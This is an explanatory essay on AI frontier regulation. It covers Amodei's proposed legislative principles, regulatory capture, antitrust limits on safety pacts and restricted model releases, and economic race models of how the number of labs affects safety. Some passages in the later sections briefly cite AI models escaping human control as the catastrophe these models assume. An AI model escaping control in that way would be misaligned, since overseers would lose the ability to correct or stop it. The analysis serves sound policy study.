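On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a wider requirement that safety keep pace with capability. InfoCom's Greek account, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), gives more detail. Government agencies or licensed private firms would run the tests. The authorities could block a model's training or use if its abilities passed certain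 limits without matching safeguards. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors.

Licensing testers could create a bottleneck. If only a few firms held licences, they might serve their largest customers first, as suppliers of scarce chips do. A start-up could then have a finished model but no test date. Congress could reduce the problem by guaranteeing each developer a test within a set time and charging fees in proportion to revenue.

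Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) thinks they could pass an AI bill but notes that the White House might resist it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei. Their bill would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

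### Would a slowdown fix the leaders' position?

Several smaller developers think that safety rules and slowdown agreements keep new firms out. David Bellamy, a scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the leaders. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), he argues that under an industry-wide freeze, whoever has the strongest model today will dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, says that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the labs that already have the most compute, capital and distribution. Both men work for developers that would lose from such an outcome, though the same is true of most people who know the business well.

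Bellamy's conclusion follows if everyone stops at once. A firm six months behind stays six months behind, while the leader keeps selling the better model and saves money for the restart. The leader's customers also have longer to build their work around its products. A start-up whose investors expected it to catch up within two years may run out of money before it does. Former FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya told NPR that locked-out companies can only sell themselves to an incumbent or close.

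A ceiling on capability would instead let followers catch up. The leader would stop at the ceiling, the follower would reach it six months later, and the two would then sell similar products. The Casar–Sanders ban would probably work this way. It might hurt the leaders badly, because companies that have spent tens of billions of dollars to stay ahead would lose their lead.

Amodei's waiting period is closer to a ceiling than to a freeze. It would restrict the use of a new model in research, not its sale to customers. Anthropic already follows a 14-day version, which covers only models that advance the frontier, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If a law also covered only those models, a follower could use its own best model in research without waiting, while the leader would lose part of the benefit of having a better one. The intelligence feedback loop would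 weaken, and the gap between them might shrink.

Other parts of Amodei's programme would make catching up harder. InfoCom reports that he wants stronger measures against distillation, better protection for secret methods, and a halt to shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The chip restrictions apply only to China, but the measures against distillation would also make it harder for an American start-up to learn from a leading firm's model. Critics worried about new entrants have focused on the slowdown, but the measures against copying look more likely to protect incumbents.

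### Do incumbents want regulation to protect themselves?

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed for their benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applies the theory to Amodei's proposal, and The American Conservative predicts that heavy rules would "strangle new companies in the cradle". Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, writes in Freedom Bunker that incumbents with large legal teams would write the rules and keep new competitors out.

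The timing gives critics some reason for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Karpf objects to letting the leading company decide what regulation should contain, not to regulation itself.

The largest companies have been divided over safety laws that they could easily afford to comply with, which suggests that capture is not the whole explanation. In 2024, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

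Lobbying has also weakened federal plans. A draft executive order of May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump postponed signing it after objections from the industry, including the venture capitalist David Sacks, and that the final order allowed only 30 days. A start-up with monthly costs of $20 million and nothing to sell would have needed another $40 million to cover the extra 60 days, while an established company could have kept selling its previous model. An industry trying to exclude newcomers would therefore have had reason to defend the longer review, though the objections may have come mostly from investors in start-ups.

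Companies can also support regulation in general while lobbying for details that suit them. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law includes third-party audits, severe-risk evaluations and a "procurement gate", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). If the gate kept unaudited developers out of government contracts, a start-up could lose an important customer before it could afford an audit.

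Amodei's outline includes terms that a company seeking only protection would be unlikely to request. InfoCom says he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the federal rules. A single national law that gave compliant companies immunity would have cost Anthropic less.

### Common rules as relief from competition

A company may also want regulation because it can ease the competitive pressure to cut testing short. If a law makes every developer test for three more months, none loses ground to the others by testing longer. The economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn reach this conclusion in a working paper that UChicago Harris (2026) summarises. In their account, executives can warn about AI, invest billions in it and ask for regulation without contradicting themselves.

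In July 2026, senior staff from several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

The two explanations imply different preferences about which firms a law should cover. A company that wants relief needs the law to bind its closest rivals and gains little from binding a start-up two years behind, while a company that wants protection would prefer no exemption for small firms. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, which has a $500 million threshold, therefore fits the relief motive better. The evidence is weaker for a follower six months behind, because a company seeking relief would also want to bind a rival that close.

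A company can have both motives at once, and a rule's effect on entry does not depend on why an incumbent supported it. A legislator worried that a bill will keep new firms out would learn more from its thresholds, fees and waiting times than from its supporters' motives.

### When competitors may agree on safety

Companies that agree to slow down when no law requires it may break antitrust law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If companies plainly agree to fix prices or limit output, courts condemn the agreement without studying its effects in detail. Courts judge most joint standards under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* explains that a court would ask whether the cooperation stays close to its legitimate purpose and whether the companies designed the standard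 to favour themselves. The companies could lose even if their concern for safety were sincere.

Suppose three labs develop and publish a common test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and each lab still decides when to release its models. This would probably be lawful, because customers gain information and no lab has given up its freedom to compete. If the labs agreed to release nothing before June, they would be restricting output. An agreement not to release any model until it passes the test falls between these two cases. It looks more like a restriction of output if the test takes months longer than its purpose requires, or if the labs can keep a new firm from taking the test.

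The Supreme Court has been sceptical of the argument that competition itself is unsafe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An AI lab that defended a joint slowdown by citing the dangers of racing would face the same difficulty.

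*Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how a safety standard can exclude an entrant. A maker of plastic pipe for electrical wiring wanted approval under a widely used safety code. Steel-pipe producers recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against approval, and the proposal narrowly failed. The Court held that the steel producers were not immune from an antitrust claim just because the private association helped shape public law. Meetings under the Accord could raise a similar problem if the signatories, most of which sell closed models, adopted a standard that open-weight models could not meet.

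Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California on 18 September, claiming that an agreement to slow development would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They rely partly on the executives' public replies to Amodei's essay. The subscribers do not object to a company choosing on its own to slow down (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

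The plaintiffs will have to show that the executives reached an agreement, not just that they praised the same idea. Google's conduct since then does not look like collective restraint, because Freedom Bunker counts four new frontier models from the company between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, but a company may lawfully do that on its own.

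Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI's Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption before they begin, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware. Both could be right, because companies can adopt outside evaluators on their own but would need much more legal protection to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI.

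AI Central reports that the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and that the antitrust agencies asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by the summer. The International Center for Law and Economics suggested that the agencies accept research collaborations whose members have a combined market share of up to 25 percent. This rule would suit small developers that want to share the cost of safety research, but the largest labs, whose cooperation would do most to slow frontier development, would probably exceed the limit.

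### Models released only to chosen partners

A developer can also limit danger by choosing who may use its model. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as far more capable than any public system and released it only to members of a consortium called Project Glasswing, who use it to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. Early access gives them time to repair the flaws before attackers have a similar tool.

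The arrangement also gives consortium members a commercial advantage. A security start-up outside the consortium has to compete with companies that use a better model, which it cannot get even by paying more. AI Central cites an argument from ProMarket, a competition policy publication, that the arrangement might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The claim would be stronger if members had helped decide which competitors to exclude, because a company acting alone generally has more freedom to choose its customers.

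Anthropic could protect the public and reduce the harm to newcomers by publishing its conditions for membership and admitting any company that met them. It might reserve some places for small firms that could not afford the security checks. It could also help by opening access after a fixed period, if tests showed that wider use had become safe.

Restricted release also keeps followers from distilling the model or using it in their own research. But it leaves customers unserved, and a rival with a similar model could sell to all of them. The commercial protection lasts only until such a rival appears, which rarely takes long at the frontier.

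## Race models in which more competitors mean less safety

Economists have used mathematical models of a race to study how the number of AI labs affects the care they take over safety, because nobody can rerun history with more or fewer labs. In most of the models below, more competitors mean less safety, for reasons that depend on what firms can win, what they can lose and what they know about each other.

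### Teams that give up safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses only its safety level, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI avoids a disaster that would ruin everyone, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

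Suppose each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, no team knows even its own skill, and a team values only its own safe victory. If all n teams choose safety s and one of them cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x. That adds s × x to its chance of a safe victory. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those victories are now less safe, which lowers that chance by x/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = 1/n. Two teams therefore each choose 0.5 and four teams each choose 0.25, so going from two teams to four raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 75 percent.

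Teams that know more take greater risks. If everyone can see everyone's skill, the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead in skill, because the runner-up might drop its own safety to zero. With two teams, the lead averages one third, so the average risk is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent when teams know less. With four teams, the lead over the runner-up averages one fifth, and the risk is 80 percent instead of 75.

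Extra teams can also reduce the risk if skill matters much more than caution and each team knows only its own skill. Suppose skill ranges from 0 to 10 while safety still ranges from 0 to 1. A highly skilled team can choose full safety and still expect to win, so a disaster can happen only if a weak team wins. A weak team might beat one rival but is unlikely to beat four. The risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

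The result also depends on how much the teams mind losing. If a rival's safe victory were worth half as much to a team as its own, two teams in the first example would both choose full safety.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but delays AGI. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does.

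In the model, each firm can expect to gain from the arrival of AGI if the number of firms is below a critical market size. Above that size, firms race even though each expects to lose. Wioletta Dziuda explains in UChicago Harris's account of the paper that a firm that leaves the race would still suffer from a disaster someone else caused, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how more competitors can mean less safety. The chance of disaster equals the share of the winner's resources spent on speed. A firm gains 1 if it wins safely, loses 1 in any disaster, and gets nothing if a rival wins safely. One unit of resources spent on speed takes ten years on average to produce a breakthrough, and firms discount the future at 10 percent a year.

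| Number of firms | Risk of disaster with 1 unit of resources each | Risk with 10 units each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | 28% |

The critical number of firms here is three. Each of the three has a 25 percent chance of winning safely and faces a 25 percent chance of disaster, so on average it gains nothing. With one unit each, each of two firms has a 38 percent chance of winning safely and faces a 24 percent chance of disaster. With five firms, the figures are 15 and 27 percent.

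The table also shows why more resources can either lower or raise the risk. Two firms expect to gain from AGI, so they spend on speed partly to get it sooner. Extra resources bring it sooner anyway, so each firm can put a larger share into safety. Five firms expect to lose from AGI, so they spend a little less on speed in order to postpone it. If all five have more resources, AGI will arrive soon whatever any one firm does, and each has less reason to hold back. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same reversal at the critical market size in their own model.

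A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests that governments might instead limit the number of competitors and give those that remain enough resources for both speed and safety. The paper also gives a reason to have a publicly supported project that puts safety first. It would add a competitor but could still make the race safer, because winning would not be its overriding goal.

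### When a lab will accept another month of delay

Gan splits racing pressure into parts that can be calculated. His model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for capability research. A lab that chooses a lower share arrives later but with more safety knowledge.

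The danger in the model is a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs. If the hazard adds up to H over time, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a total of 1.39 gives 75 percent. V is the fall in H, in percent, if every lab takes one month longer.

Now suppose that only one of N equal labs takes another month. It runs one Nth of the industry's research, so it reduces the total hazard by V/N. But it also receives its payoff a month later, which lowers the payoff's value by the monthly discount rate, r, and it is less likely to beat its rivals.

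To find the second cost, let Π be the value of the prize for commercial leadership and B the value of each surviving lab without it. A number called κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds. If a lab's chance of winning is p, a month's delay reduces it by κp(1 − p). Equal labs each have a chance of 1/N, so the reduction is κ(N − 1)/N². The lab loses that fraction of Π, out of an expected value of Π/N + B. Its proportional loss is therefore:

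[κ(N − 1)/N²] × [Π/(Π/N + B)] = κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB)

Here π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value. The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + κ(N − 1)π/N. Multiplying by N gives the condition for racing, which holds at the speed where labs no longer want to slow down or speed up:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The first term, Nr, is the sum of ordinary impatience, r, and the hazard externality, (N − 1)r, which arises because each lab considers only its own share of the industry's danger. The second term is the fear of losing the prize. If a rule delayed all the labs together, no lab's odds of winning would change, and all of V would count. The labs as a group would then slow down until V = r.

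### Two, three and four labs

Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month and κ at 0.075, and assumes that the prize is worth three times as much as a lab without it (Π = 3B). With two labs, π is 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. It falls to 0.5 with three labs and about 0.43 with four. The catastrophe probabilities in the last column are scenarios rather than estimates.

| Labs | π | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Total per month | Compute spent on capability research | Modelled probability of catastrophe |
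|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |

As labs are added, the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's value, but the extra rival matters more. With three labs, each accepts a delay only if it reduces hazard by at least 8.3 percent a month, 33 times the reduction they would require under a common rule. The best common rule would lengthen the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe to 6 percent. It would also cut research to 0.06 percent of compute, which is hard to imagine any lab accepting. If the rule could delay arrival by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 47 percent.

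The 75 percent in the table comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. Gan therefore assumes that three labs race and uses the model to work out what could make them do so.

Assuming a lower risk of catastrophe makes the labs' decisions less extreme. If racing at that speed carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, the refitted model gives 1.7 percent a month for three labs instead of 8.3 percent, and a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8 percent. If the assumed probability is below about 12 percent, no value of κ fits, because impatience and the hazard externality would lead the labs to spend more than half their compute on research even with no prize for arriving first.

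In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the probability of catastrophe have been only 5 to 10 percent. The comparison is loose because the model assumes a takeoff at full speed and the surveys do not. It still shows how much the importance of the contest depends on the probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows.

In the 75 percent scenario, removing the contest for the prize would lower the probability to 12 percent. Keeping the contest but making each lab account for all the danger of its own research would lower it to 33 percent. The contest and the labs' disregard for danger strengthen each other, because a lab that ignores most of the danger gives more weight to what it gains from speed.

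### When each lab brings its own danger

The table assumes that adding labs does not change the industry's total hazard at a given research share, so a fourth lab would divide the same hazard among more labs. But a new lab may increase the total, because its own models could escape control and its staff could make mistakes.

Gan therefore tries a version in which every lab carries a fixed hazard, equal to one third of the total for three labs. The condition becomes:

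V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π/(Π + NB)

With the same values as before, the right side is 7.5 percent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. A fourth lab no longer makes the others ignore more of the danger, but it does reduce what each lab can expect to win, so each may slow down a little as the fourth and fifth enter.

Total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because more labs are each adding danger. A regulator could therefore see every lab become more careful while the industry as a whole became more dangerous. Gan found this increase in total risk numerically and did not prove that it holds for other values.

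### Restraint by one lab or by all

If one of three labs cuts its research to the level of the best common rule, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The modelled probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement the same rule would achieve if it applied to all three labs. But by Gan's formulas, the first lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent.

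Smaller acts of restraint require less sacrifice but also have less effect. The probability falls to 68 percent if one lab cuts its research to 10 percent of compute, and to 52 percent if all three do. Anthropic's decision to delay a training run by six weeks or more was a much milder form of such restraint.

When one lab slows down slightly, its rivals may speed up. Their chance of winning rises, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, but each month of speed may also gain them more. In Gan's model, when N labs are nearly level, rivals slow down only if the prize, Π, is more than N(N − 2) times B. This is always true with two labs, but the prize must be more than three times B with three labs and more than eight times B with four.

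In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' more hopeful model, a firm that can convincingly commit to a slower, safer approach leads its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may gain.

### Open publication and the White House Accord

Labs would also slow down in Gan's model if they all published every capability finding immediately. They would then share a single frontier, so no lab could get ahead and the contest would disappear. Each lab's research would also move every lab forward, so the ratio of its effect on the danger to its effect on the arrival date would be the same for the lab as for the industry. The condition becomes V = r, as under a common rule, and no longer depends on the number of labs.

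Real publication would fall short of this. A lab that publishes a discovery three months late gets a three-month lead, and research that it keeps secret gives it a longer one. Foreign rivals could read the findings too. Investors might also refuse to pay billions of dollars for research that competitors receive free. The model leaves out this problem because contributing to the common pool has no separate cost. Labs have lately been publishing less, which moves the industry further from this case.

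The White House Accord leaves each lab free to choose its speed, so in the model three labs still face the 8.3 percent condition. The Accord's audits could lead labs to spend more on safety, but the labs would offset part of the benefit by doing more capability research. Gan finds that if every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, they would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking the compute from their customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent.

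The calculation provides little evidence about whether the audits would work. An auditor could do good by finding a dangerous fault and having it repaired, but a model of compute shares leaves out that benefit.

### Whether firms can see each other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine why it is so hard. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Only further development carries a risk of disaster, and a disaster ends both firms' profits.

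If two firms can each see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where it would stop even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. The same holds for any number of firms, so if they can all see each other perfectly, adding more firms does not by itself prevent them from stopping.

Stopping first is less attractive when the rival takes time to notice. The first firm to stop loses profit while its rival keeps improving, and it is still exposed to the danger the rival creates. If the delay is long enough, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster, meaning that neither can do better by changing its plan alone. Stopping early can also be an equilibrium, and the model does not determine which one the firms will reach.

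In one of the paper's examples, firms discount the future at 10 percent per period. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 50 percent per period, its rival's progress lowers it at 25 percent, and a period of racing has a 63 percent chance of ending in disaster. Racing forever is no longer an equilibrium once the average delay in news is shorter than 15 periods. The danger is so high that even slow news is enough to rule out endless racing, provided each firm is sure that the other is rational.

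### What happens without trust

They may not be sure. *Racing to Ruin* also considers firms that fear their rival is of a "crazy" type that never stops. With the same numbers and an average delay of two periods, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational:

- Below about 9 percent, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, rational firms might stop together at once or might race forever.
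- Above about 17 percent, it can pay to stop first. If each firm thinks the other has a 50 percent chance of being rational, two firms that are in fact rational race forever with a probability of at most 4 percent.

These thresholds are low because the assumed danger is large. A firm facing a smaller danger would need more confidence in its rival before it stopped.

Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can undermine an agreement to stop, unless the news is fast enough to make stopping first worthwhile. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8.3 percent chance that the other is rational. If news takes an average of three periods to arrive, the firms could still agree to stop on a certain date, because waiting to check would be dangerous. If the average delay falls below about 2.3 periods, waiting becomes safe enough that each firm would rather let the other stop first, and the agreement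 collapses. Stopping first and relying on the rival to follow becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.6 periods.

### Keeping pace with safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model firms that can pause and restart, as real firms can. They also add a safety threshold that rises steadily over time, for example as alignment research advances. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. Pacing means increasing capability exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

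Greater danger makes it easier for firms to sustain pacing, or advancing no faster than safety does. In an example with invented rates, a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit at an annual rate of 100 percent, its rival's progress at full speed lowers that profit at 80 percent, and safety advances half as fast as a firm can. If the hazard above the threshold is constant and below 10 percent a year, the two firms cannot sustain pacing. Between 10 and 50 percent, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 50 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

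A firm that suspects its rival of secretly racing has less reason to hold back. In another version of the model, each firm sees the other's progress only when the other releases a new system. A firm could therefore race in secret until its next release and gain a lead before its rival reacted. If firms discount the future at 30 percent a year and the hazard is 15 percent, they can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about seven months between development and release. At a hazard of 20 percent, they can sustain it with a delay of up to about 14 months.

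*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* suggests that outside evaluators working in the labs could shorten the delay by tracking AI systems before their release. Amodei's first step would put such evaluators in place. Shortening the delay is a benefit of audits that Gan's model leaves out, because its labs choose a constant speed and never react to what they learn. But evaluators can reassure a rival only if the rival learns what they found, and the Accord does not require labs to publish their audits.

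### How realistic the assumptions are

All these models depend on a large reward for being ahead. RAND, an American research organisation, makes a similar assumption in its model of countries racing towards AGI, and the results suggest that countries will continue to have reasons to accelerate. The commercial evidence for such a reward is mixed. On Epoch AI's index, the median lead lasts about seven weeks. In Gan's model, a seven-week lead over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33 to 36 percent. If the contest were half as sensitive to a lead as he assumes, the modelled probability of catastrophe with three labs would fall from 75 to 49 percent. But today's short leads may be a poor guide to a time when AI does most of the research and a small lead could grow quickly.

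The models also assume that a catastrophe ruins every firm, which gives firms a shared reason to stop. This assumption fits AI escaping human control better than it fits a chatbot giving bad advice. Many accidents would hurt mainly the firm responsible and might even send customers to its rivals. None of the models gives firms a reason to consider the public's losses as well as their own. If firms did consider them, they would find it easier to slow down together.

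A firm's decision to stop also depends on whether stopping removes the danger, as it does in the main version of *Racing to Ruin*. If the danger instead remains after development stops, the firm continues only if the percentage gain in profit exceeds the increase in danger divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing danger. With a discount rate of 10 percent, an existing danger of 10 percent and an increase in danger of 5 percentage points, profits would have to rise by more than 0.05/0.20, or 25 percent. If the existing danger were 90 percent, the threshold would be only 5 percent, because the firm would have little expected future profit to lose. A firm that could raise its profits by 10 percent would stop in the first case and continue in the second.

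Most of the calculations treat the firms as identical, but OpenAI and Mistral are not equal competitors. Gan's formula gives a lab six months behind three tied leaders a 17.5 percent chance of winning, compared with 27.5 percent for each leader. If that is right, the followers in Epoch AI's data already add to the pressure on the leaders. But if leaders react only to rivals that could overtake them within weeks, a new firm behind the frontier would have little effect on their safety work.

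Finally, the models take the number of firms as given, although investors decide whether to finance an entrant partly based on what they expect it to earn. Fear of disaster may do little to discourage them, since staying out of the market would not protect them. Gan also keeps each lab's compute constant when he changes the number of labs, so going from three labs to two removes a third of the industry's compute. In a real merger, the two labs would probably combine their chips and might advance faster than either had before.

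Even if Gan's figures are right, the number of labs matters less than whether a shared rule binds them. Keeping out a fourth lab lowers the modelled probability of catastrophe from 81 to 75 percent, while a shared rule that delays three labs by at most a year lowers it from 75 to 47 percent.

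## Models in which fewer competitors do not mean more safety

In the race models, firms neglect safety because they fear losing to a rival. A monopolist without that fear still has a reason to take too little care, because it bears only part of the harm it causes. It may also have reasons to neglect safety that a competitive firm does not have.

### What a monopolist would release

Even without rivals, a monopolist will release a risky system too readily if its liability is too low. Suppose the firm earns 10 from a release, its customers gain another 10, and the system could cause harm of 100, of which the firm would pay 20. The firm will release the system if the chance of harm is below 50 percent, but the release benefits society on balance only if that chance is below 20 percent.

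A liability of 50 would make the firm stop at 20 percent too, because total harm would then be twice the liability, just as total benefit is twice the profit. This satisfies the rule of Choi and colleagues, who assume that an unsafe system earns nothing. Their assumption lowers the two thresholds to 33 and 17 percent, but a liability of 50 still makes them equal.

The rule works only if the firm can pay the full liability. A firm with assets of 30 would treat a liability of 50 as if it were 30. In the first version of the example, it would then release at any chance of harm below 33 percent.

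### Whether to test first

Choi and colleagues then let the monopolist choose between releasing the system at once and spending the first of two periods testing it in private. The test never flags a safe system as unsafe, but it misses some unsafe ones. Releasing the system shows whether it is safe, and if it does harm, the firm withdraws it before the second period. The table continues the example with a test that catches 80 percent of unsafe systems and two periods that are weighted equally.

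| Best decision | Firm liable for 20 | Society, or a firm liable for 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Release at once | Chance of harm below 38% | Below 20% |
| Test, and release if the test finds nothing | 38–71% | 20–50% |
| Never release | Above 71% | Above 50% |

Too little liability therefore makes the monopolist test too rarely as well as release too much. A weak test worsens the problem. If the test catches fewer than half of the unsafe systems, it isn't worth waiting for in this example, because releasing the system reveals more about its safety. The firm would then release immediately at any chance of harm below 50 percent, although society would want immediate release only below 29 percent.

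A release can serve as an experiment only if the firm can end it. A firm can shut down a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model.

### When two firms release too early

Suppose two firms have similar systems. If both release in the same period, they split the market equally. If one releases first and its system proves safe, that firm keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives. The systems' risks may also be correlated, since developers build many AI systems from the same few models or by the same methods, and such systems are likely to share flaws.

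Suppose a system earns a profit of 10 if it is safe and incurs a liability of 20 if it is unsafe, and the chance that it is unsafe is 35 percent. Releasing it in the first period then loses 0.5 on average (an expected gain of 6.5 minus an expected liability of 7). If the test is perfect, the firms learn nothing extra from an early release, so together they would do best to wait. But each firm also gains from being first if both systems turn out to be safe and the firms compete in the second period.

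| Share the first firm keeps | Risks of the two systems | Gain from being first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Identical | 0.65 | Both release at once |
| 60% | Independent | 0.42 | Both release or both wait |
| 55% | Independent | 0.21 | Both wait |

In the top row, the gain of 0.65 exceeds the loss of 0.5, so each firm releases regardless of what its rival does. Each earns 3 instead of the 3.25 it would have earned if both had waited. If the harm is 100, the public also faces an expected harm of 35 that the test would have prevented. Identical risks encourage this race because if one firm's system is safe, its rival's is too, which makes an early lead more valuable.

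With independent risks and a 60 percent share, neither firm wants to release first. But if one does, the other wants to follow, because the two then split the loss, and 0.42 is more than 0.25. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Both firms would be better off waiting, and they might do so if each trusted the other to wait.

### When two firms wait for each other

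If tests are less accurate, a rival's release becomes a useful source of information. Suppose there is a 42 percent chance that the systems are unsafe, both are safe or both unsafe, the test catches 65 percent of unsafe systems, and the first firm keeps only 51 percent of the market. Each firm's expected profit is then:

| | Rival releases | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases | 1.60 | 0.36 |
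| Firm waits | 2.84 | 0.47 |

Each firm earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does. If the rival releases, the firm that waits learns whether its own system is safe without releasing it, and loses almost none of the market. Both firms therefore wait, although each would have earned more if both had released.

A monopolist with one such system has nobody to learn from. It expects 3.20 from releasing at once and 2.86 from testing first, so it releases at once. In this case, removing a competitor brings the release forward and, if the harm is 100, raises the expected harm from about 24 to 42.

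Choi and colleagues call the delay "insufficient entry" because it lowers the two firms' profits. Whether society also loses depends on how the liability compares with the harm. With harm of 100 and a liability of 20, the firms are too ready to release, and free-riding partly corrects this. If the harm were only 40, a liability of 20 would be right, and the delay would cut society's expected gain from 6.4 to 1.9.

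Firms may also hold back when their risks are unrelated. If being first brings little advantage and a rival's system will probably fail, a firm can wait for the rival to withdraw and then have the market to itself.

### The three regimes

Choi and colleagues combine these forces in a version of their model where liability equals profit and the two periods matter equally. They compare what competing firms do with what the same firms would do if they could agree on their first release dates. As the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the possible distortion changes from a race to the bottom to insufficient entry, and then disappears. The table gives the ranges that follow from their formulas.

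| Share the first firm keeps | Race to the bottom | Insufficient entry | No distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50–55% | 55–73% | Above 73% |
| 75% | 50–60% | 60–73% | Above 73% |
| 90% | 50–64% | 64–73% | Above 73% |

In each of the lower ranges, the distortion appears only for some combinations of test accuracy and correlation. Above 73 percent, neither firm releases in the first period, with or without competition. The percentages are high because the liability is low. If the liability were 99 times the profit, a race could begin just above 1 percent.

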